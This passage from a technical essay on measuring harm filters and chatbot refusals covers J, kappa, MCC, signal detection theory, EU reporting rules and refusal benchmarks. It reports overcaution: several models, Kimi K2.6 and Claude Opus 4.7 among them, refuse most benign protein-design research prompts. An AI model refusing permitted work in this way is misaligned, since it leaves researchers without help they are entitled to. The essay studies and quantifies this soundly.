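An expensive reference causes the opposite problem. If a human reviewer has a J of 0.85, a filter with a J of 0.70 has a skill of −1 relative to the reviewer. That is a good reason not to replace the reviewer with the filter, but it has little bearing on whether to use the filter on millions of posts that no reviewer will read.

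Finally, the skill ratio becomes unstable when the reference is nearly perfect. If the reference has a J of 0.95, a filter with a J of 0.96 has a skill of +0.20 and one with a J of 0.94 has a skill of −0.20. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 benign items, a difference of 0.01 in J is only about one standard error.

AILuminate's grades for individual hazards could have this problem as chatbots improve, because each grade depends on 1,000 prompts. If the reference gave three violating answers for a hazard, a chatbot with the same underlying violation rate would give five or more about 18% of the time and be graded Fair or worse. It would give one or none about 20% of the time and be graded Very Good or Excellent.

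Supporters of a stronger reference can answer most of these objections by reporting both zeros. In the keyword example, the developer would publish a J of 0.70 measured from chance and a skill of 0.33 measured from the list, along with H and F for both the filter and the list. The zero for chance stays fixed when rivals improve, and the zero for the list helps an operator decide whether to replace the list. This takes little extra work, since the developer only has to run the list on items that already have labels. AILuminate would need more work, because MLCommons would first have to add benign prompts to the test.

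## Should the score fall when harmful content is rare?

A filter that catches 90% of harmful posts and flags 5% of benign ones has a J of 0.85 no matter how common harmful posts are. Its kappa is also 0.85 if half of all posts are harmful, but only 0.25 if one in a hundred is. Whether the score should fall depends on whether it is meant to describe the filter itself or the flags it produces on a particular service.

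### One covariance, three divisors

Kappa, MCC and J all start from the number of hits beyond what chance would give. Suppose 83 of 1,000 items are harmful, and a judge flags 196 items and catches 63 of the harmful ones. Flagging 196 items at random would catch 16.3 on average, so the judge has 46.7 more hits than chance. Ebert and Milne point out that correct negatives always exceed chance by the same number, and misses and false alarms each fall below chance by that number. Dividing it by 1,000 gives the covariance of labels and flags, 0.0467.

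In general the covariance is π(H − b), which equals π(1 − π)J. The three scores divide it by different things:

- J = covariance / [π(1 − π)]
- MCC = covariance / √[π(1 − b) × b(1 − π)]
- κ = covariance / ½[π(1 − b) + b(1 − π)]

The terms π(1 − b) and b(1 − π) are the expected shares of misses and false alarms from random flagging at rate b. Kappa divides by their average and MCC by their geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the average, so MCC is always at least as far from zero as kappa.

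The divisors are positive wherever the scores are defined, so all three scores are zero for the same filters, those with no skill. J, kappa and MCC are equal when the filter flags content exactly as often as harm occurs. Otherwise, they can give the same filter different values and rank two filters differently.

The Clayton score divides the same covariance by b(1 − b). Doolittle's first measure is J times the Clayton score, so it equals the square of MCC.

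### Two judges that change places

Collot and colleagues compare two pairs of judges on sets of 1,000 labelled responses. In one set, 8.3% of the responses break the rules, and in the other 20% do. The counts and J come from their paper, while kappa and MCC are arithmetic from the counts:

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct negatives | Misses | J | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% set, eager judge | 63 | 133 | 784 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.427 |
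| 8.3% set, sparing judge | 47 | 69 | 848 | 36 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.423 |
| 20% set, eager judge | 50 | 20 | 780 | 150 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 20% set, sparing judge | 40 | 0 | 800 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

On the first set, the eager judge scores higher on J, the sparing judge scores higher on kappa, and the two score almost the same on MCC. The eager judge's covariance is 25% larger, and J divides both covariances by the same number, so its J is also 25% larger. Its kappa is lower because kappa's divisor is 37% larger for the eager judge. The divisor is larger because flagging 196 items at random would produce more errors than flagging 116.

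Collot and colleagues consider the eager judge the right choice because it preserves more of any true difference between chatbots, but its reported rates are also noisier. The noise in a reported rate is proportional to √[b(1 − b)], and MCC is J × √[π(1 − π)] / √[b(1 − b)]. For chatbots whose violation rates are near 8.3%, MCC therefore ranks judges by how far a real gap stands out from the sampling noise, and the two judges are practically tied. On this measure, the sparing judge would be about 3% better if the chatbots' rates were near 3%, and the eager judge about 7% better if they were near 20%.

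An operator using the judges as filters would instead weigh misses against false alarms. The eager judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is worse than four false alarms. Accuracy doesn't help with either choice, because the judges get 84.7% and 89.5% right, while flagging nothing would get 91.7%.

On the 20% set, J and kappa are slightly higher for the eager judge, while MCC is clearly higher for the sparing one, which raised no false alarms but missed four violations out of five. Opitz warns that MCC tends to be higher for classifiers that give one answer much more often than the other, whatever the mix of items. Relative improvement over chance, a score from criminology, gives the sparing judge a perfect 1 because it divides the covariance by the largest value possible at the filter's flag rate. Ebert and Milne reject this score because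 they think only a forecaster with no errors of either kind should get the maximum.

### The kappa paradox and the fall in precision

The table takes the filter from the opening example, with H = 90% and F = 5%, and changes only the prevalence:

| Prevalence | J | Accuracy | Kappa | MCC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 67% |
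| 1% | 0.85 | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 95.0% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 2% |

As harmful content becomes rare, accuracy rises slightly while kappa falls almost to zero. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. When harm is very rare, kappa is roughly 2πJ/F, where π is the proportion of content that is harmful, F is the false positive rate, and J is the true positive rate minus F. Making harm ten times rarer therefore divides kappa by about ten. MCC falls with the square root of π, so it is divided by only about three.

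Collot and colleagues object to kappa when one class is rare. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) argue more generally in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that the number of events should not affect an assessment of a forecaster's skill, because the forecaster has no control over it. They call a measure base-rate independent if it depends only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Such a measure is useful for tracking a filter over time. If a filter's kappa drops from 0.74 to 0.25 between two months, the filter may have become worse, or harmful posts may have become rarer. A change in the number of harmful posts can't by itself lower J, which is H − F.

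On the other hand, the last column describes a real problem for whoever has to read the flags. Precision is πH/b, and in terms of odds,

harmful flags / benign flags = (harmful posts / benign posts) × (H/F).

A flag from the filter multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 18 at every prevalence, so odds of 1 to 999 rise to only about 1 to 56. For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, a filter with a hit rate of 90% would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.9%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the rate would need to be below 0.09%, which is hard to measure on a test with a few hundred benign items.

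Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Opitz suggests estimating the latter from the hit rate on labelled data, the flag rate on new data and a guess at the new prevalence. If the filter has a hit rate of 90% and flags 6% of live posts, and about 1% of live posts are harmful, its precision is roughly 0.01 × 0.90/0.06, or 15%. Opitz describes this as an idealized approximation because it assumes that the filter catches the same share of harmful items on the new data.

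### Claude Haiku on a million news comments

The scores can diverge widely in practice. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) uses Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, to label 1,251,487 news comments that crowd workers had already rated. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Haiku has a hit rate of 65.1%, a false-alarm rate of 18.8%, a flag rate of 22.3% and a kappa of 0.25.

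The three rates imply a prevalence of about 7.6%, which matches the crowd's labels. They also give Haiku a J of 0.46 and an MCC of 0.29, with about 22% of its flags correct. Its accuracy is about 80%, compared with 92% for a filter that flags nothing. Haiku raises about 3.5 false alarms per hit, so it is worth using as a filter only if a miss is worse than 3.5 false alarms.

Yue also had Haiku rate a 5% sample of the comments from 0 to 100, and flagged the highest-rated ones until the flag rate matched the crowd's. Kappa, J and MCC are equal at that flag rate, and all three were 0.31. This version has a higher kappa than the one that flags more comments (0.31 to 0.25) but a lower J (0.31 to 0.46). The prompts and samples differ, but the pattern is the same as for the two judges.

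The study also shows that J, although independent of the base rate, still depends on what kind of benign comments are in the test. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it, or a form of it, four or more times. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Replies deeper in a thread address another commenter more often, so Haiku's false-alarm rate depends on which part of a discussion the comments come from. Ferro and Stephenson's definition of base-rate independence allows for this by requiring the benign items in a test to be representative of benign items in use, and likewise for the harmful ones.

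This can produce a false trend. By the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of reply. If Haiku's errors were unrelated to reply depth, its labels would show a fall of J times that, or about 0.06 points. Instead, they show a rise of 0.93 points. Dividing by J, the textbook correction for a labeler's error rates, increases the false rise to about 2 points. A high kappa would not rule out a false trend either. Yue proves that a labeler with the crowd's flag rate and a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

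### Scores for very rare events

The examples so far keep H and F fixed while π falls. Ferro and Stephenson instead make an event rarer by tightening its definition. They use 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland and raise the threshold for how much rain counts as an event. As the threshold rises, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall towards zero, so J does too, even though it is base-rate independent. Kappa and MCC also usually tend to zero, while accuracy tends to 1. Good and bad forecasts then get similar scores on all these measures.

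The same difficulty would arise if a developer narrowed a filter's target from insults to threats, and then to credible threats against a named person. If J fell, the developer would know that the narrower task is harder, but not whether the filter is losing skill faster than expected.

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, proposed measuring the speed of the decline instead:

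EDS = (log π − log H) / (log π + log H).

If an event occurs on a share π of occasions and forecasters predict it as often as it occurs, random forecasts produce hits on a share π² of occasions. When the event becomes ten times rarer, hits therefore fall to a hundredth of their previous number, compared with a tenth for perfect forecasts. The extreme dependency score (EDS) tends to 0 for random forecasts and is 1 for perfect ones. For the rain forecasts at Eskdalemuir, it settled near two-thirds, which implies that hits would fall to about a sixteenth if heavy rain became ten times rarer.

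The EDS formula omits F, which is a serious fault for filters because one that flags everything has H = 1 and gets a perfect EDS of 1. Forecasters are supposed to prevent this by first adjusting their forecasts to predict as many events as occur. EDS also depends on prevalence, but unlike kappa, it rises as events become rarer. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, a system with H = 55% and F = 5% gets 0.59 when 10% of occasions are events but only 0.34 when 30% are.

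They proposed the extremal dependence index to correct both faults:

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

EDI is zero for random flagging, where H = F, and depends only on H and F. Like MCC, it is undefined for a filter that flags everything or nothing. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds matching terms for 1 − H and 1 − F, so that swapping the roles of harmful and benign items doesn't change the score. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.72 on EDI and 0.75 on SEDI.

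These scores would suit a developer comparing a filter across narrower and narrower kinds of harm. They are less suited to predicting how useful the filter's flags will be. The filter with H = 90% and F = 5% has an EDI of 0.93 at every prevalence, even when harmful content is so rare that 98% of its flags are wrong.

### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The choice of score has legal consequences in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argued that platforms could report high accuracy for poor systems if the term were taken literally.

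To show this, they built a filter from ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million comments from the same archive of news comments that Haiku labelled. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of about 94.1%, since about 5.9% of the comments were toxic.

The keyword filter's rates imply a lower J than Haiku's (0.31 against 0.46) but a higher kappa (0.39 against 0.25). The two samples differ, and the keyword filter had an advantage because its words came from a classifier trained on the archive's own labels. If both filters kept their rates at the prevalence in Haiku's sample, Haiku would be the better filter only if a miss were more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

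Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report precision and recall. They connect precision to freedom of expression, because each false alarm removes a lawful post, and recall to protection from discrimination, because each miss leaves hateful content online.

The draft reporting forms required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The European Commission's final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), require separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. Platforms have had to collect data for these forms since 1 July 2025. They must also describe how they calculated the figures, and may add other figures, such as the false-alarm rate.

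The forms don't ask for a baseline, but a reader can often reconstruct one. If P is precision and all three figures come from one representative sample of posts, then

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2H + H/P).

The reader can calculate the accuracy of flagging nothing, the false-alarm rate, J and kappa from π, H and P. But accuracy has to be reported precisely, since rounding 94.6% to 95% changes the estimated prevalence a lot.

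Another difficulty is that the wording limits these figures to "automatically removed content". Accuracy calculated only on removed posts is precision, because the filter flagged every post in the sample. Recall can't be calculated from removed posts alone, since it also depends on the harmful posts the filter missed.

### Estimating recall from rare misses

A platform can estimate its hits by labelling a random sample of the posts its filter removed. It must also estimate its misses by labelling posts the filter passed, where harmful ones may be extremely rare. To estimate the harmful share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

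96 × (1 − p)/p

posts, where p is the harmful share of passed posts. For the keyword filter, p is 4.1%, so about 2,250 labels are enough. Recall would then be known only to lie between roughly 29% and 38%. If p were one in a thousand, the platform would need about 96,000 labels.

Wei and colleagues reduce the labeling needed by using stratified sampling. A trained classifier scores the passed posts, and the platform sorts them into bins by score. Reviewers label a random sample from each bin, with more labels where the answers vary most, and the platform weights each bin's harmful share by the bin's size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people supply the labels and every bin gets sampled. In simulations on the news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

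Estimating the miss rate can still take many labels when misses are very rare. Suppose a filter passes a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier puts 600 of these among its 10,000 highest-scoring posts. Even with the best split of labels between those 10,000 posts and the rest, the same precision takes about 48,000 labels, because the other 400 harmful posts are scattered among 990,000. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate, because the platform knows how many posts it removed and can label a sample of them to estimate how many were benign.

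### Choosing a score

Someone comparing filters can choose a score by deciding what they want to know. The last column shows what happens if harm becomes very rare but H and F stay the same:

| Question | Score | As harm becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the filter separate harmful posts from benign ones? | J, with H and F | No change |
| Which judge will show a gap between chatbots more clearly in a sample of a given size? | MCC, at the chatbots' violation rate | Falls |
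| How far do the decisions improve on the same number of random flags? | Kappa | Falls |
| How likely is a flagged post to be harmful? | Precision, at the service's prevalence | Falls |
| Does skill last as the definition of harm narrows? | EDI or SEDI | No change |
| Does the filter do less damage than allowing or blocking everything? | Relative value, at a stated λ | Falls at a fixed λ |

Readers can't work out the other scores from kappa or MCC alone, because many different pairs of H and F give the same value.

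## Is a greater readiness to refuse an improvement?

Here the classifier is a chatbot's own decision to refuse or comply. The chatbot may refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes harm better, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. J, kappa and MCC give no credit for refusing at random, but all three can change when a chatbot becomes readier to refuse without getting better at recognizing harm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide from uncertain evidence, separates the two causes.

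### Evidence and threshold

Suppose each request gives the chatbot some amount of evidence that it is harmful, and the chatbot refuses whenever that amount is above a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. A question about killing a Linux process may look worse than a politely worded request for something dangerous. The usual version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell-shaped normal curve for each kind of request, and that both curves have the same standard deviation. Two numbers then describe the chatbot:

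- discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average harmful request and the average benign one, in standard deviations
- the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those averages.

A positive c means the chatbot needs more evidence than the midpoint before it refuses, and a negative c means it needs less.

Both numbers come from H and F. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. With the midpoint at 0, the harmful curve has its centre at d′/2 and the benign curve at −d′/2, so

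z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d′, and adding them gives c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had almost the same J on Hu's test, and their d′ values are fairly close, at about 2.1 and 2.3. But the criterion c is about −0.4 for Gemma and +0.5 for gpt-4.1-mini, which means Gemma was much readier to flag.

J and d′ are both zero whenever H = F. (If a chatbot refuses everything or nothing, z is infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts.) But moving the threshold can change J without changing d′. A chatbot with a d′ of 1.8 might refuse 80% of harmful requests and 17% of benign ones, for a J of 0.63. With a much higher threshold, it might refuse 10% and 0.1%, which would lower J to 0.10 but leave d′ at 1.8.

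With equal standard deviations, J is largest when c = 0. Lowering the threshold towards the midpoint raises H faster than F, so J increases. Lowering it further raises F faster than H, so J decreases.

### How system prompts move the criterion

A system prompt is the text that an operator gives a chatbot before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether such prompts change d′ or c. It used eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague Refuse prompt told the model to be "safety-first", an explicit one described what to refuse, and the clearest ones added what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

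Ten open models received the same 850 requests under every prompt. Of these requests, 600 were unsafe and 250 safe, though most of the unsafe ones came from a different source than the safe ones. The table gives the effect sizes for all 13 models as partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and whatever the analysis leaves unexplained:

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
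|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The models differed greatly in both d′ and c. Changing the prompt mostly changed c. Its mean was 0.553 under Answer prompts and 0.302 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under the Refuse prompts. As the prompts became clearer, c also fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while mean d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

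The results for the other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are much less certain because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. Even with the three wordings of a prompt pooled, complying with one unsafe request would lower an otherwise perfect model's d′ by about 0.5. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 against Astra's 3.14 is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The main result does not depend on these three models. When Gupta and Tanwisuth left them out, prompt family had an effect of 0.063 on d′ and 0.360 on c. On the 28 shared requests, the effects were 0.060 and 0.215.

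The d′ values also depend on the task. Llama-3.1-8B had a J near zero when Hu asked it to flag content, but a d′ of 1.79 for its own refusals here.

### Two readings of a higher J

Take a chatbot with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in this study, and move its criterion from the Answer mean to the Refuse mean:

| | c | H | F | J | Kappa, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prompts | 0.553 | 74.1% | 4.0% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
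| Refuse prompts | 0.302 | 81.5% | 6.7% | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Refusing more readily raises J by about 0.05, although d′ is the same by construction. If 1% of requests are harmful, kappa falls, because most of the extra refusals are of harmless requests.

On one reading, the gain is real, because users experience a chatbot's decisions, whatever produced them. This chatbot now refuses 7 more of every 100 harmful requests, but also about 3 more of every 100 benign ones. On a balanced test, its error rate falls from 14.9% to 12.6%.

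The other reading is that the model has learned nothing. An operator could produce the same gain by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and reverse it just as easily. If a developer reports that J rose from 0.70 to 0.75 after more safety training, the training may have had no more effect than that sentence would.

Both readings are correct, but they matter to different people. A developer who claims that a model has become better at recognizing harm should show a higher d′, or a higher H at the same F. An operator who must use the model as it is needs to know whether the new threshold suits the service, and neither J nor d′ measures that. Among 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the shift stops about 7 more harmful requests and blocks about 264 more benign ones. It is worthwhile only if complying with one harmful request is worse than about 36 needless refusals.

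Under the same assumptions, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − π)/(πλ)] / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 1% of requests are harmful and λ is 10, the best c for this chatbot is 0.96, so even the Answer prompts make it too ready to refuse. If λ is 50, the best c is 0.28, which is close to the Refuse mean. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly suggest designing prompts to give a criterion that fits the relative costs of the two errors.

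Experiments on a different decision support the idea that moving a threshold helps some models and harms others. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied when models choose to act, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. The team made several models readier to act by adjusting their internal activations and then training each model to imitate its adjusted copy. Sensitivity, the paper's term for discriminability, did not change significantly. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready.

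Dong and colleagues also warn against comparing criteria from different benchmarks. The midpoint depends on the items in the test, so a c of 0.3 on one set of requests does not mean the same as 0.3 on another. Replacing easy benign requests with ones that sound dangerous would raise F and lower c, even if the chatbot's actual threshold stayed the same. The comparison between Answer and Refuse prompts avoids this problem because each model received the same requests under both.

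### Refusals of biological research prompts

*RefusalBench* shows that refusal rate can be a very poor way to rank models. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set covers the same kind of protein-design task with three targets. The benign target is a human protein, the borderline one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from a more tightly controlled organism. Nineteen models responded to every prompt five times, and their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

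The benchmark calculates J by treating dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse and benign prompts as the ones to answer. It also has a separate set of 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help with causing harm. The last column uses those 15 in place of the dual-use prompts:

| Model | Refused overall | Benign (F) | Dual-use (H) | J | J, explicit harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
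| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grok had the highest J of the 19 models but ranked seventh by refusal rate, while Kimi ranked first by refusal rate and thirteenth by J.

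J depends on both how well a model distinguishes harmful from benign requests and its threshold for refusing. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini imply d′ values of about 1.0 and 0.8, which are proportionally much closer than their J values of 0.30 and 0.13. Gemini scored lower mainly because it seldom refused. Under the equal-variance model, its J would be about 0.32 if its threshold were midway between the means of the two distributions.

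The change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 is harder to interpret. *RefusalBench* calls it a calibration regression, because refusals of benign prompts more than doubled while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%. That is plainly worse for researchers with benign projects, but it need not mean that the newer model is worse at telling the prompts apart. If the true H was 99.8% and the threshold fell far enough to explain the rise in F, H would rise to about 99.997%, and both figures would appear as 100% in 235 trials. The direction of the changes also fits a lower threshold, since 23 prompts changed from answered to refused, going by the majority of the five answers, and none changed the other way. The threshold may not be the model's own, because the benchmark measures the responses customers receive, which also depend on any separate filter that Anthropic runs around the model.

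J also depends on the choice of harmful items, as the two J columns show. Gemini recognized nearly all the explicit requests but answered most of the dual-use ones at least in part. Whether that is a failure is debatable, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. The low J is evidence that Gemini treats the dual-use targets much like human ones, but it doesn't show that Gemini can't recognize harm.

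System prompts affected some of these models far more than others. In a smaller test with four alternative prompts, overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. An instruction to refuse when in doubt caused most of the variation. A ranking by refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on which system prompt the evaluator chose.

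### The Refusal Index for factual questions

A similar problem arises when a model refuses a question because it doesn't know the answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Refusal Index that is meant to stay the same when a model merely becomes more cautious. The index is the rank correlation between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it would answer incorrectly. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

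An ordinary test does not give those probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation in two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, but must answer those same questions in the second. Each question is then classified in a two-by-two table as refused or answered and as right or wrong. The researchers assume that each of these two classifications comes from applying a threshold to a hidden normal variable, and they find the correlation ρ between the two variables that best fits the table. The index is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), where π is the mathematical constant, not prevalence.

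Suppose a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it refuses 500, including 375 that it would get wrong. The fitted ρ is 0.71, the index is 0.69 and J is 0.50. If the model became less ready to refuse but ρ stayed the same, it might refuse only 159 questions, including 146 that it would get wrong. J would fall to 0.27, but the index would still be 0.69. The implied d′ would rise only slightly, from 1.35 to 1.41.

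Real models came close to this pattern. The researchers gave five models four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. The standard deviation of the refusal rate across prompts averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 22% for an F-score that combines correct answers with attempts and 9% for the Refusal Index. The Refusal Index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%.

The index can be stable for one model and still rank several models inconsistently. Across eight test settings, agreement between the index's rankings was 0.47, where 1 means the same order every time, compared with 0.90 for the F-score. Pan and colleagues then removed the part of each score that accuracy and refusal rate could predict. Agreement was then 0.49 for the index and fell to 0.39 for the F-score, where random scores would give 0.25. The index therefore seems to measure something beyond accuracy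 and refusal rate, but its ranking of models still varies a good deal from test to test.

### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among benign ones. Researchers can check this by measuring H and F at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F). Equal variance gives a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence varies more among harmful requests, the slope is below 1, and d′ changes when only the threshold moves.

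*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the slope for three small language models answering factual questions. It used the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer as evidence for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. For the two models trained to follow instructions, it was usually between 0.5 and 0.7.

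These were not refusals, and the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact slopes may not apply to safety tests. Unequal variance still seems plausible there, because harmful requests range from blatant to carefully disguised. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal variance without testing it.

The assumption can matter even for small shifts. Under Answer prompts, the chatbot had an H of 74.1% and an F of 4.0%. If the true slope is 0.6 and only the threshold moves, raising F to 6.7%, H rises to 78.8% instead of 81.5%. J then rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and d′ falls from 2.40 to 2.30, although the evidence available to the chatbot is unchanged. The largest difference in mean d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth highlight, 2.46 under Answer prompts against 2.25 under Evidence prompts, is only about twice the fall in d′ here, so some of it could come from a moved threshold.

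A common remedy is to estimate the slope, s, and use

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

which is 2.06 at both thresholds in this example and equals d′ when s is 1. It needs measurements at two or more thresholds, and anything else that changes between them will distort the slope.

Cacioli also found that some controls that appear to change only the threshold have other effects. Raising the temperature moved the criterion but also increased the measured separation between correct and incorrect answers, even as the models answered fewer questions correctly. A cautious system prompt made the two instruction-trained models refuse 8% to 11% of questions. It hardly moved the criterion for the answers they gave and reduced dₐ by 0.11 to 0.25. Telling a model to be careful may therefore make its judgments slightly worse as well as more cautious.

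### Clarifying questions and partial help

A two-by-two table has no place for a chatbot that asks what the user means, or that declines part of a request and helps with the rest. The evaluator has to count such a response as a refusal, count it as compliance or leave it out. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. It refuses 60 of the harmful ones and 5 of the benign ones, and asks a clarifying question about 30 of each:

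| Clarifying questions count as | H | F | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 90% | 35% | 0.55 | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| Left out | 86% | 7% | 0.79 | 2.53 | 0.20 |

The same responses make the chatbot look reluctant to refuse or very ready to, and leaving out the questions greatly improves its apparent ability.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every response except a refusal as compliance when they calculated d′ and c. They therefore scored a safe alternative to a harmful request as a miss, which probably explains part of the positive c they found. In a separate analysis, they sorted responses into six types, including clarifying questions and safe help. Prompts that encouraged clarifying questions raised the share of those questions from 32% to 47% of responses, a change mostly invisible in a table of refusals. Refuse prompts raised refusals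 by less, from 16% to 21%.

Safe help is also hard to identify. A language model assigned the types from the responses alone. When one person checked 105 responses, the model agreed on 18 of the 21 that the person called refusals but only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. It labelled 15 of those 27 as compliance and six as refusals. Of these two errors, only the second affects d′, because safe help and compliance both count as non-refusals.

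Partial help was common in *RefusalBench* too. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help on 64%. Across 18 of the 19 models tested (all except Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super), the refusal rates imply a J of 0.22 if partial help counts as compliance. J falls to 0.17 if partial help counts as refusal, because models also gave partial help on many benign prompts. Neither way of counting shows how dangerous the help was, since a partial answer could be a complete protocol with a warning or a pointer to harmless information.

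An evaluator could instead give each type of response its own penalty, separately for harmful and benign requests. This also adds new trivial policies to the comparison, such as always asking a clarifying question without reading the request. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful, and the penalty is 1 for a needless refusal, 10 for complying with a harmful request and 0.2 for any clarifying question. The average penalty per request is then 1.0 for complying with everything, 0.9 for refusing everything and only 0.2 for always asking. That makes asking look better than it is, because the chatbot will still have to decide whether to help once the user replies. A fair test would have to continue the conversation until the chatbot helps or refuses.

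## When a random flagger is the wrong zero for a learned filter

Every random flagger has an expected J of zero, so a J well above zero on a large test rules out luck. But a learned filter can still score well without recognizing harm. It may respond to where an item came from or to a few alarming words, or it may have seen the item and its label in training. Its developer may also have tried twenty versions and published the best one. A random flagger has none of these advantages, so its expected J of zero can be too low a baseline for a learned filter.

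### Mixing items from different sources

Suppose a test takes 100 items from each of two sources. The first has 90 harmful items and 10 benign ones, and the second has 10 harmful and 90 benign. A filter flags a random 90% of the first source and a random 10% of the second. Within each source it flags harmful and benign items at the same rate, so J is zero in both. Over the whole test, though, it gets 82 hits and 18 false alarms, so J is 0.64. Kappa and MCC are also 0.64, because the filter flags half the items and half are harmful.

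When a filter flags at random within each of two sources, its pooled J is the product of two differences:

J = (b₁ − b₂) × (h₁ − g₁).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the flag rates in the first and second sources, h₁ is the share of all harmful items that come from the first source, and g₁ is the share of all benign items that do. In this example, b₁ − b₂ and h₁ − g₁ are both 0.8.

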